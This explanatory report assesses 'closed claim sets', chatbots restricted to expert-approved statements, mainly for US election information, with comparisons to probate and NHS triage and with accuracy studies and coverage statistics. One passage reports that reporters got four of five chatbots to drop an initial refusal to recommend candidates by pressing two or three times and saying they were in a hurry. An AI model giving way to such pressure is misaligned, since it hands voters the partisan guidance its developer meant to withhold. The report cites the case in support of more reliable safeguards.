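# Closed Claim Sets: Limiting High-Stakes Chatbots to Approved Statements

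## What it means to limit a chatbot to approved statements

A closed claim set is a finite, versioned collection of statements that experts have approved, and a chatbot built on one may assert only those statements. The design might suit services such as medical triage, legal help and voting information, where a single wrong answer can do serious harm. People check each statement before the chatbot can use it, whereas in an ordinary chatbot a language model composes a new answer to every question and nobody checks it before the user reads it.

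Few published studies test the design under this name. Most of the evidence comes from services that restrict their answers more loosely or restrict something else, so the strictness of the restriction matters in each case.

### One question, three answers

Arizonans who vote by mail sign the ballot envelope, and county officials compare that signature with the one on file. If the two don't match, the voter can still confirm their identity so that the ballot counts, which election officials call "curing" the ballot. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot how long they have to cure their ballot.

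In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put that question to six general chatbots, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Seven of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong. Five of the six chatbots gave a deadline of five business days after the election, but the rule for 2026 was five calendar days. For the primary on Tuesday, July 21, the correct deadline was Sunday, July 26, and a voter who relied on the chatbots' deadline of Tuesday, July 28 could have turned up two days late.

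Telling the chatbot to rely on official pages might not fix the problem here. The official page for the statute, the Arizona Legislature's *16-550. Receipt of voter's ballot; cure period; tracking system*, gives the deadline as the "fifth business day" and does not mention any temporary exception. But near the end of a long 2024 act, the Legislature overrode the statute for federal elections in 2024, 2025 and 2026 without rewriting it. A summary of the bill, the Arizona Legislature's *HB 2785* (2024), describes the change as "session law", meaning law that remains in the act and never enters the permanent code. So a chatbot could quote the state's website correctly, link to it, and still mislead the voter. Something like this may well have happened in the test. GPT-5.5 drew 95 percent of its citations from government pages and had the best overall record of the six models, but it got this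 deadline wrong too. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute Arizona's poor results to a lack of easily discoverable, current information, since all the models struggled there to a similar degree.

The third chatbot is hypothetical. It can only show text that somebody has already approved, and a suitable text exists for this question. *Arizona Voters Have Until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26, to Cure* (2026), from the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, gives primary voters the exact deadline. The model only has to find the sentence with the deadline. It can't turn calendar days into business days, because it doesn't write the answer.

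The sentence about July 26 is a claim, meaning a statement that is either true or false. To put it in a closed claim set, the people running the service need to store a claim record, which contains more than the sentence. Here is what the record might look like.

- Statement: If officials could not match the signature on your early ballot, you have until 5:00 p.m. on Sunday, July 26, 2026 to correct it.
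- Source: section 22 of House Bill 2785, and the Secretary of State's notice.
- Applicability conditions (facts about the user or the date that must hold for the claim to be true of that user): the voter returned an early ballot in the July 2026 primary, and signed the envelope.
- Approver: the named official or lawyer who checked the statement against the act.
- Expiry date: July 26, 2026, at 5:00 p.m.

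The expiry date matters because the deadline is due to change. Votebeat (2024) reported when the bill passed that lawmakers had made the shorter period temporary to win votes for the deal, and that the deadline would return to five business days after the 2026 elections. Unless the legislature changes the law again, the answer that chatbots wrongly gave in 2026 will be correct in 2027, and a service that kept a general "five calendar days" record would misinform people.

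Binding, the last basic term, refers to the technical means of keeping the chatbot's output within the approved set. An instruction to "use only these statements" is a request, and whether the model follows it depends on how language models produce text.

### How a language model writes, and what retrieval changes

A language model is a program that calculates how probable each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is in a given text. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the program to improve its predictions over an enormous quantity of text, then train it further to give helpful answers. The model learns a great deal of accurate information this way, but it does not store that information as a list of sentences that someone could read and correct. When a voter asks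 about signatures, the model generates the answer as it responds.

True and false sentences come out of this same process. "Five business days" and "five calendar days" are equally good English, and the model's choice between them depends on the patterns it learned and the text it is given. The older Arizona rule had years to spread across the web, and models reproduce it, as one would expect. Further training makes errors rarer and can teach a model to express doubt, but the basic process doesn't check the finished sentence against the law, so a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. De la Fuente and colleagues found that the same model got an issue right in one answer and wrong in another, and that models often gave definite answers where the rule was conditional or had recently changed. Meta's Muse Spark chatbot twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4, 2026, which is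 a day late.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the usual remedy. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents (the open web, or a library that the developer has chosen) and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model then writes its answer with those passages in view. This helps. In the same test, only a third of the answers without any citation were complete, probably because the model had not searched at all. But RAG by itself does not limit the model to a closed set of claims, because it restricts only what the model reads. The model can still misread a passage, mix it with something from training, or draw a conclusion that no document contains. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) mentions a study commissioned by The New York Times in which Google's AI search summaries frequently cited pages that did not support the summaries'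 claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information in 2026, yet Schaul and Duncan's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026) still found ChatGPT listing a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

### What a designer can fix in advance

A chatbot's designers can fix the questions users may ask, the wording of the answers, their factual content, or only the sources behind them. The strictest and loosest services describe themselves in similar terms, so anyone evaluating one has to find out which of these it fixes.

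Arizona's BallotBot, a virtual assistant for voters in English and Spanish, is at the strict end. The state announced an updated version on July 8, 2026, according to MeriTalk SLG. The Arizona Secretary of State's Office calls it "AI-powered" and lists topics such as registration deadlines, ballot tracking and identification requirements. Users cannot type anything. They tap or click options from a list, according to StateScoop's *Arizona secretary of state expands AI chatbot ahead of midterm elections*, and tapping "Something else" brings up a phone number and an email address. StateScoop also pointed out that such a tool doesn't require AI, and the office did not reply when asked why it used the technology or which platform it ran on. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that every option leads to a stored text, though that would be the obvious way to build it. If every option does, an official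 could read every possible answer in an afternoon. The drawback is that voters have to recognise their own problem in a list someone else wrote.

A looser design, called word-for-word display, lets people type questions in their own words but keeps the wording of the answers fixed. A voter writes "they say my signature is off, am I too late?", the model picks an entry from the set, and ordinary software shows the stored text unchanged. The model cannot write a new entry, though it can pick the wrong one.

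Some services will want answers that sound more natural. They can keep the factual content fixed and let the wording vary, using what this report calls checked rephrasing. The model rewords approved claims, and a second step tests whether the new wording adds or changes anything. For example, the check might pass "You have until Sunday at 5" but should reject "You have until the end of Sunday", which changes the deadline. The service stays limited to approved claims only if the check catches such changes.

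The loosest approach is to fix only the sources. VoteMate, a nonprofit's election assistant, answers questions from ballot data supplied by the organisation Democracy Works and from other sources that Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes as trusted and verified. The researchers working with VoteMate had earlier built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. These ratings are an encouraging sign of trust, but voters who need a guide are poorly placed to catch its mistakes, and the team also plans a separate audit of VoteMate's accuracy. A service of this kind has no closed claim set as defined here, however good its sources are, because nobody approved the sentences that users read.

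### The safety argument and its three gaps

The case for closing the set fits in three lines:

1. Every approved claim is true.
2. The chatbot asserts only approved claims.
3. Therefore the chatbot asserts nothing false.

The argument is valid, so if the first two lines are true, the third must be. No one can make such an argument for a general chatbot, where the best available evidence is an error rate on a sample of questions. De la Fuente and colleagues coded 12 percent of English answers as outdated or inaccurate. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR, puts the figure for seven chatbots in October at 13.9 percent, with 5.9 percent of answers containing errors that could mislead a voter. Such rates may fall, but a voter can't use them to determine whether the next answer is wrong. A closed set replaces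 an unlimited number of possible answers with a list that people can check in full.

The first premise fails if a rule changes and nobody updates the record, and the second fails if the chatbot makes a claim outside the approved set. Even if both hold, the conclusion concerns only what the chatbot asserts. A voter also needs an answer that fits their own case, covers what they have to do and leaves them believing the right thing.

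A claim can be true in general but false for a particular user. The July 26 deadline applied to signatures that officials could not match. For a voter who forgot to sign the envelope, the statute sets a different deadline of 7:00 p.m. on Election Day, which in the primary was five days earlier. The deadlines also differed for the November election. VoteFromAbroad.org's *Ballot Curing* lists November 3 for a missing signature and November 8 for a mismatched one. A service could easily get this wrong by relying on the Secretary of State's notice. Its text refers to a signature "discrepancy", but its headline gives voters until July 26 to cure "signature issues", which surely include an unsigned envelope. A chatbot that displayed this official headline word for word would have sent a voter who forgot to sign to the county office after the deadline.

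A needed claim may also be missing from the set. Our voter now knows the date and asks how to fix the signature without driving to the county recorder's office. According to the ACLU of Arizona's *What is ballot curing?*, that depends on the county, since some verify voters by phone and others use a text-message program. A chatbot limited to statewide claims can't answer the question, even though it says nothing false. General chatbots can also give accurate answers that leave out information voters need. In early 2026 States United found no factual errors in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search to the routine questions it tested, a much better result than the later studies got with other questions. Yet ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4 percent of its answers, and 88.9 percent of its lists of candidates for governor were incomplete.

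Finally, true claims may imply a false one, because listeners infer more from a statement than its literal content. Linguists call this implicature. The Citizens Clean Elections Commission's *November 3, 2026 Arizona General Election* states that polls are open from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. A voter in a long line at 6:55 p.m. could reasonably conclude that it is too late to vote and that they should go home. But polls stay open until everyone in line at 7 p.m. has voted, as 866 Our Vote explains.

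In another example, the Arizona Secretary of State's Office reminded voters on October 27, 2026, that the deadline to return an early ballot by post was "today". Someone reading this on October 28 might throw the ballot away, even though voters could still drop it off until 7 p.m. on Election Day, according to The Copper Courier's *5 key dates to know in Arizona's 2026 midterm elections*. The article also describes mailing a week ahead as a recommendation, because what matters is when the ballot arrives, so "deadline" was imprecise. An approver checking the reminder for truth might still have passed it.

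## Deciding whether a service suits a closed set

A closed set is expensive to run. Somebody has to write every record, get an expert to approve it and replace it when the rule changes, and users still go without an answer whenever the set doesn't contain one. A task is a good candidate if it passes four tests:

1. Some authority's answer settles the matter.
2. Users keep asking the same questions.
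3. The answers change on dates that somebody can know in advance.
4. A wrong answer costs the user much more than no answer.

### Polling hours, probate forms and chest pain

Polling hours suit a closed set well because state law sets them, thousands of voters ask about them in the same week, and they rarely change at short notice. A voter given the wrong closing time may arrive too late to vote, but one who gets no answer can still check the state's website or call the county.

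Other voting questions are harder. "Who is running for governor?" fails the third test for months because candidates keep filing and withdrawing. It passes once officials certify the ballot. Until then, a service could omit the list and send voters to the official filings. "Where do I vote?" depends on the voter's address, so the useful record is a link to the state's lookup tool. General chatbots already tend to do this. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2 percent of its answers about the nearest polling place, compared with 33.6 percent of its answers to other questions.

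"Whom should I vote for?" fails the first test. Bot Mutiny describes how NPR's reporters posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", four produced lists of candidates. If a closed set contains no recommendations and the binding works, users can't get one by asking again.

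Voting also does worse on the third test than one might expect, because court rulings aren't scheduled years ahead. In 2025 a court held that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope can't by itself disqualify a Pennsylvania mail ballot. The following June, de la Fuente and colleagues found that all six chatbots they tested still gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both. Election dates can also change, as the date of Arizona's 2026 primary did early that year. So a voting service needs someone to monitor court rulings and legislation as well as the election calendar.

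Probate is the court process for settling a dead person's estate. "Which form do I file?" passes the first test, since the court that receives the form decides what it will accept. The same questions come up with every estate, and some changes follow a timetable. California adjusts the limit for its simplified small-estate procedure every three years, on April 1, and the limit that applies depends on the date of death. The result on the fourth test is less clear, because a wrong form often means only a rejection and a second trip, but a missed deadline for contesting a will may be final. A closed set could cover forms, fees and deadlines, though local rules may multiply the number of records. It could not answer "Should I contest my father's will?", which calls for a lawyer's judgement about one family.

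Similarly, a closed set can cover only some questions about chest pain. Doctors broadly agree that someone with symptoms of a possible heart attack should call an ambulance, so a set can contain that instruction. But nobody can tell from a typed message whether a user's pain comes from the heart, because that takes an electrocardiogram and blood tests, so "This is probably a pulled muscle" should never be a record. The questions repeat, but people describe the same pain in many different ways, which makes it hard to match a description to the right record. Medical guidance usually changes slowly, but not on a fixed timetable.

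The fourth test causes the most trouble here. A user who gets no answer about polling hours loses a few minutes, but one who gets no answer about chest pain may decide to wait, which could be as deadly as false reassurance. A chest-pain service's default therefore has to be an instruction, such as to call the emergency number, rather than "I don't have an answer to that". As a result, some people with harmless pain will go to hospital.

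### Estimating coverage from a question log

Before building anything, a team can check whether questions repeat, using a log of real questions, perhaps from a phone line, an email inbox or a website's search box. The team uses the log to estimate coverage, the share of users' in-scope questions for which the set would hold an adequate answer.

The team removes out-of-scope questions and repeats from the same person, then sorts the rest into types. Two questions belong to the same type only if the same record would answer both. "When do polls close?" and "Can I still vote at 6:30?" are probably one type. Questions about a missing signature and a mismatched signature are two types, because the deadlines differ in Arizona.

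Suppose the log has 2,000 questions, and 140 of them are of a type that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next question will be of a type the team has never seen:

*number of types seen once ÷ number of questions = 140 ÷ 2,000 = 7 percent*

This works because any question in the log can be treated as if it had just arrived after all the others. Its type is new if no other question in the log shares it, which is true of 140 of the 2,000. If a type has probability *p*, the chance that a given question is of that type and no other question in a log of *N* shares it is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). Summing this over all types gives both the expected share of questions in the log whose type appears only once and the chance that a question arriving after *N* − 1 others is of a new type.

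So a team that writes an answer for every type in its log should expect coverage of about 93 percent at most. Many teams will skip the rare types, and the same trick covers that case. If the team only writes records for types it has seen at least twice, the question it took out needs two companions in the rest of the log, which means its type must appear at least three times in total. Say that 60 types appear exactly twice and 40 appear exactly three times:

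| Team writes records for types seen | Share of logged questions answered | Estimated share of new questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| at least once | 100% | 93% |
| at least twice | 93% | 87% |
| at least three times | 87% | 81% |

The middle column shows the figure a team would get by checking its set against the same log it used to write the set. This figure is too high in every row, since some rare types got records only because they happened to appear in that log.

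The 7 percent estimate also has sampling error. With *N*₁ types seen once and *N*₂ seen twice, a common approximation for the standard error is √(*N*₁(1 − *N*₁/*N*) + 2*N*₂) ÷ *N*. Here that is about 0.8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5 percent.

The bigger worry is that the estimate assumes future questions will come from the same mix as the logged ones and arrive independently of each other. Elections violate both assumptions. A log from March will contain few questions about fixing a rejected ballot, and one court ruling can prompt hundreds of people to ask something that nobody had asked before. The source of the log matters too, because a chatbot with a fixed menu records only the questions on that menu. A team should at least use a log from the same stage of a previous election and estimate the busiest week separately.

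The result also depends on how the team sorts the questions. Broader types produce fewer one-offs and so a higher coverage estimate. Two people can sort the same few hundred questions separately and compare the results to see how much this matters. The estimate also counts every question equally, so the missing 7 percent could include the ones where a user most needs help.

### How accurate the alternative is

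A user who doesn't have a closed service will often ask a general chatbot, so the decision depends partly on how accurate general chatbots are. In early 2024, experts tested five leading models for *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) and found that the answers were often inaccurate, misleading or harmful. Results from 2025 and 2026 are better, but they range from no errors to a 90 percent failure rate.

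States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, got the best result. In September and October 2025 it collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in six states. It asked only how to register and when the primary and general elections were. Google's answers contained a factual error 6.9 percent of the time (about 15 answers) and ChatGPT's 8.2 percent (about 23). A second round in January and February 2026 collected another 402 answers from three of those states and found no errors.

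The results of 8 percent and zero, a few months apart, aren't directly comparable. The second round had a longer list of questions, on matters like voting by mail, candidates and vote counting, and covered fewer states. More importantly, Google changed its product halfway through. From about February 2, it often replaced its written summaries of election topics with a nine-word introduction to a list of links. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through a Google account with a history of election-sceptic browsing took this form, as did many from a private browser window. Google's perfect score is therefore partly due to not answering, since a list of links gives no deadline that could be wrong.

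Finding no errors in a sample also doesn't mean the error rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent answers contain no errors, the true rate is below 3 ÷ *n* with 95 percent confidence. Leaving out those 79, there were at most 323 written answers, so the error rate for these questions could still be about 1 percent. Even that rate would be low, and the chatbots were getting the facts right on routine questions in these three states.

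The chatbots often left candidates out, though. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time, but that figure rests on a small sample (the published percentages fit 16 lists out of 18). Arizona, which had at least nine declared candidates and more still filing, contributed most to the problem. Across both platforms, every Arizona list was incomplete, compared with 77.8 percent in Michigan and 44.4 percent in Pennsylvania. In CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts*, Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, said that answers would name the Republican and the Democrat but leave out third-party candidates, so voters would think only two people were running.

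Google's switch shows another risk of relying on a general product. Before the switch, 55.6 percent of the private-window summaries mentioned an official state election site. Afterwards none of the links-only answers did, even though the average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, because there was no longer any text identifying the official link. The summaries came back on some days in February and then vanished again. When States United asked Google's AI why, it mentioned accuracy, publishers' concerns and making search easier to monetise, though a chatbot's account of its owner's motives is weak evidence. The change itself is well documented, and anyone who sends voters to a general chatbot has to accept that its owner may make a similar change in an election year.

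### Why other studies found far more errors

De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers in their June test. Of the English answers to ordinary voter questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete, and another 16 percent were incomplete or unclear. Their questions were harder than those of States United. More than half concerned procedures or recent changes specific to one state, and the researchers chose ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute. Seven of the 12 answers to an Ohio question about voting after missing the address-change deadline were outdated or wrong. A Minnesota question about absentee ballots also got seven outdated or wrong answers out of 12, as models repeatedly gave an old rule about who can witness a ballot.

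De la Fuente and colleagues also scored answers more strictly than States United, which marked an answer inaccurate only if it contained an incorrect claim and recorded completeness separately. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote a full answer to each question beforehand, with deadlines and exceptions, and marked a chatbot down if a voter following its advice could have their ballot rejected. But they warn that their results reflect higher-risk states, and they ran each question only once per model and language.

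A much larger study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good supports the same conclusion. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 closely fought races. The 13.9 percent error rate that NPR reported for voting logistics comes from this study. According to Bot Mutiny, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, with Claude wrong or outdated one time in three on voting questions and ChatGPT one time in ten.

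Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had done part of their work through its API, the connection that software developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared the two routes and found similar answers. De la Fuente and colleagues also used APIs for five of their six models. This is a fair caveat about what ordinary voters see, but the API results are probably more relevant to someone building a service, because a service built on a general model would normally use the API.

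Forum AI, a startup that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news, and The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the election answers failed. This is the most alarming number, but it is very weak evidence of whether a voter would miss a deadline, because a failure could be a factual error, political bias or a poor choice of source. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, gives the example of citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. Only 36 percent of election answers contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with help from specialists, and Anthropic responded by asking to see the data.

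Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, ran a different test. They posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing the chatbots. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, discusses the results with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory, but half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down. This is hardly a flaw in the chatbots, but users still can't check the claims.

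Answer length probably explains some of the gap as well, because a long rebuttal of a fraud theory contains many more statements that could be wrong than a reply to "When is the primary?" does. If each factual statement has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, an answer with 20 statements has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

For a voting service, the study by de la Fuente and colleagues is the most useful of these, because they consulted current and former election officials about the questions and scored the answers by what could happen to the voter. Their results also show that web search doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that its Sonnet 4.6 model searched the web on 95 percent of midterm questions, and concludes that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date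 information". When de la Fuente and colleagues tested the same model in June with search switched on, it gave accurate and complete answers to 64 percent of the English questions.

Only 55 percent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, and most of the drop from English came from missing details. When asked in Spanish whether one can vote by mail, the models gave a complete answer 42 percent of the time, 35 percentage points less than in English. A closed set could help a lot here, because a translator can put each approved record into Spanish once, and a reviewer can check that every deadline and exception is still there.

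None of these studies tested probate or any other area of private law, and assuming that their results carry over would be risky. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that elections attract official guides and heavy press coverage, which models can draw on, and that less visible civic processes get much less of both. A county court's filing rules get very little. A legal-help team should run its own comparison before it decides. It could take 200 questions from its log, have a lawyer write a full answer to each, put each question to a current chatbot several times, and count the answers that would lead someone to miss a deadline or file the wrong thing.

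Some tasks clearly don't need a closed set. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as those who used a search engine. Someone who wants to understand a debate about housing policy has no single authority to consult, can read further, and loses little if one detail is wrong.

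### If general chatbots keep improving

Better general models make a closed set harder to justify, because the users it turns away could have had a correct answer elsewhere. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the June test, gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the English questions. The team in the example above would cover 81 percent if it wrote records only for types it had seen three times. It would answer fewer people well than GPT-5.5 did. Its only advantage would be that the others get a referral instead of an answer that might be wrong. The choice between the two depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

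Better models will probably avoid many of the remaining errors. In Ohio, the best model was accurate and complete 83 percent of the time and the worst 30 percent, so a more capable model helps with complicated rules. In Arizona, where the current rules were hard to find, no model exceeded 70 percent. A closed set has an advantage there because a person can look up the law once and write it down. But the act that changed Arizona's deadline is public, so a model that searched more thoroughly might also find it.

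Showing that a model is good enough doesn't get easier as models improve. By the rule of three, a team that wants to be confident that a chatbot errs less than once in 1,000 answers needs about 3,000 checked answers without a single error, and it has to start again when the developer updates the model. An expert can read 300 approved records in a few days, and the records stay the same until somebody edits them. The team would still have to test whether the chatbot picks the right record, but a better model should also be better at picking.

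A team could also close only part of the service. The service would use approved records for deadlines, eligibility and emergencies, and a general model to explain concepts such as provisional ballots. Claude and ChatGPT already do a modest version of this by showing a fixed link to a trusted election site below many election answers. Schaul and Duncan report that the warnings and referrals inside chatbots' voter guides were much less prominent than the hundreds of words of purported facts around them.

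But users' questions don't divide so neatly. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail, the kind a mixed service might leave to the general model. Only 9 of those 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of the 9 explained that a ballot without them could still count.

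## Writing, approving and maintaining the claims

A team that decides to close the set can use the log from its coverage estimate to see which questions need claims. It can consider more than frequency when choosing which claims to write first. The *Adult Office Hours Update Letter* from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, a company that writes protocols for nurses who triage patients by phone, gives four reasons to put a topic first: many people call about it, it is risky, it has a high profile, or it tends to cause problems. By that standard, a voting service should write its claims about rejected ballots early, even if few voters ask about them in March.

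The whole procedure has eight steps:

1. Collect real questions and choose which to answer.
2. Draft claims from official sources.
3. Split sentences that contain more than one claim.
4. Attach the applicability conditions.
5. Get an expert to approve each record.
6. Set an expiry date.
7. Publish the approved records together as a numbered version.
8. Withdraw any record that turns out to be wrong.

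### One registration deadline, written out

Drafters rarely have to start from nothing. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Best Practices* (2025) offers local officials suggested answers to common questions, which they can adapt or use as they are. But these answers are written from the federal perspective, and registration deadlines vary by state.

Suppose a Wisconsin voter asks in September 2026 how long they have to register. A drafter might write, "You can register online or by mail until October 14, and you need a Wisconsin driver's license or state ID." That sentence contains three claims, and the third is wrong for some people. According to sample guidance for the state from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles election data, only the online system requires a Wisconsin license or ID, and people without one can register by mail. A mailed form must also be postmarked by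 October 14, while an online form must be submitted by 11:59 p.m. that day.

The drafter should split a sentence wherever one part could be false while the rest is true. Here that produces separate records for the online deadline, the mail deadline and the ID rule. The first might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | WI-register-online-2026-11, version 1 |
| Statement | To vote in Wisconsin's November 3, 2026 election, you can register online until 11:59 p.m. on Wednesday, October 14, 2026. |
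| Source | Wisconsin Statutes, section 6.28, checked against the state Elections Commission's calendar |
| Applicability conditions | The user is eligible to vote in Wisconsin, is asking about the November 3 election, wants to register online, and has a Wisconsin license or state ID with their current address on file |
| Approver | A named election lawyer or official, with the date of approval |
| Expiry date | October 14, 2026, at 11:59 p.m. Central time |
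| Check early if | A bill or court ruling affects registration in Wisconsin |
| Show after expiry | The record on registering in person |

Without its conditions, the claim is only "You can register until October 14". The next table changes the state, the method and the date in turn.

| Situation | Actual deadline | What happens to someone who relies on October 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, online, November 2026 election | October 14 | They register in time |
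| Arizona, online, same election | October 5 | They are nine days late |
| Wisconsin, at the clerk's office, same election | October 30 | They may give up with 16 days left |
| Wisconsin, at the polling place, same election | November 3 | They may stay at home, although they could register and vote that day |
| Wisconsin, online, April 2027 election | March 17, 2027 | They miss the election by months |

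North Dakota doesn't register voters, so any registration deadline would be wrong there. Democracy Works, which supplies election data, stores separate deadlines for online, mailed and in-person registration, and notes whether a mailed form must be postmarked or received by the date. Ballotpedia, another supplier, also has separate fields for them.

Software can catch some mistakes without an expert. In Democracy Works' sample data for Wisconsin, an election dated November 3, 2020 has registration deadlines in February 2023. The organisation labels the sample as fictional, so the mismatch isn't evidence about the quality of its live data, but software could reject any record with a registration deadline later than the election.

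An expert has to catch the rest. Suppose 5 percent of drafts contain an error and a reviewer catches 90 percent of those errors. In a set of 300 records, 15 would start out wrong, and an average of 1.5 would remain wrong after one review. A second reviewer would cut that to 0.15, but only if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both check Arizona's ballot-curing deadline on the legislature's statute page, both will approve the wrong deadline, so the second reviewer should start from a different source. Democracy Works' *Building Trust in Elections Data* describes a similar process, in which researchers compare several government sources where they exist, ask officials when a website is unclear, and track bills in every state.

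### How large a claim should be

Democracy Works' sample answers vary widely in length. One is a single sentence stating that Wisconsin offers in-person registration on Election Day. Another explains how to vote by mail, what to do if the ballot doesn't arrive, how to return it, how to check its status and what to do after moving house.

A chatbot can use the short claim in answers to many questions and combine it with other claims, but the short claim leaves out that the voter has to bring proof of residence. The long claim keeps such details together, though a voter who only wants to track a ballot has to read through the rest. The long claim also goes out of date faster. If each fact has a 5 percent chance of changing within a year, independently of the others, a claim with ten facts has about a 40 percent chance of needing a new approval that year (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

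Short claims create a different problem for the approver, because two true claims can mislead when they appear together. A set of 300 claims contains 44,850 possible pairs (300 × 299 ÷ 2), and reading each claim separately doesn't show how any pair will read together. This is one reason to approve whole answers instead.

A reasonable rule is to keep two facts in one record if a user who saw only one of them might do the wrong thing. Care advice items from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content are often about this size. One fever item in its *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026) tells parents to dress the child in one layer unless the child is shivering, and warns them never to bundle up a baby under one year old. Putting "unless shivering" in a separate record would make the instruction wrong for some children.

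A record can also be too small to be a claim. Much of Democracy Works' data is bare fields, such as a date and a time, and "2026-10-14" isn't true or false until somebody puts it in a sentence. An expert could approve a template such as "To vote in [election], you can register online until [time] on [date]", and ordinary software could fill it in.

### Keeping approved claims current

A claim about a deadline expires when the deadline passes. Most claims have no built-in expiry date, so the team should choose a review date for each record. *Updating* (2024), from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, points out that recommendations within a single medical guideline need updating at different rates. When the review date passes, the safest default is for the software to stop showing the record until somebody renews it. This reduces coverage somewhat, but it prevents old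 rules from staying on display when the team is too busy to review them.

The team also needs to record checks that changed nothing. The Federal Voting Assistance Program, a US government program for military and overseas voters, publishes a time stamp for each state's deadlines in its *eVAG API*. Alabama's is from January 2026 and Alaska's is from February 2025. An outsider can't tell whether staff have since checked Alaska's deadlines and found them correct, or haven't checked them. NICE, England's health guidance body, addresses this problem in a draft process, *Ensuring that guideline recommendations are current and accurate*, which allows reviewers to leave a guideline unchanged and publish a statement that it is current.

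Democracy Works maintains its data continuously. It keeps election dates apart from general state instructions, which change less often, and marks each election as expected, active or past. If no Spanish text exists, the field comes back empty, so a chatbot using it has nothing to show and won't silently fall back on English. Democracy Works (2026) says it covers elections in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people and sends out emergency changes, such as extended voting hours.

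OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) reports that this data was live in ChatGPT across the US by October 20, two weeks before the midterms. Google has worked with Democracy Works since 2018, and the organisation's *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) lists AI Mode and AI Overviews, Google's AI search features, among the products that would show the information. As described, though, both arrangements fix only the sources, as VoteMate does. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) explains that some platforms answer directly from the data, some send voters to a trusted page, and some do both. De la Fuente and colleagues ran their June test before the data was live in ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much the data helped.

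Medical triage services issue updates in scheduled releases. NHS Pathways is the system behind England's 111 health line and more than half of its 999 emergency call services. Advisors without clinical training ask callers questions, starting with the most dangerous symptoms, until the answers lead to an outcome such as an ambulance. NHS England's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), a reply to a coroner, reports that the system is used for over 2.5 million assessments a month across phone, online and face-to-face services. The questions and outcomes are fixed, but advisors are also supposed to probe in their own words, so the system is less restrictive than a closed claim set.

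A new version of NHS Pathways typically comes out every 12 weeks, and staff have to train on each one. The five releases in its *2025 archived clinical release notes* were 12 to 14 weeks apart. For the June 2026 release, the team had to reword questions that mentioned only an adrenaline injection, because the UK regulator had approved a nasal spray (NHS Pathways, 2026). A service with hundreds of records needs a way to find every one that a change like this affects. The same release gave some people with painless skin lumps a less urgent outcome, partly to ease demand on GPs. Approved medical content can therefore reflect how busy GP surgeries are, and the approver should record such reasons.

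NHS Pathways fixes urgent problems without waiting for the next release. It aims to provide a fix or workaround within 24 hours if its content may be a root cause of death or serious harm and the risk needs urgent action. A group with at least two doctors and two nurses or paramedics discusses each reported problem. Staff then check the logic, wording and clinical content of any change and run test scenarios. A few providers try the new version on live calls before everyone gets it. An independent group of senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges oversees the outcomes.

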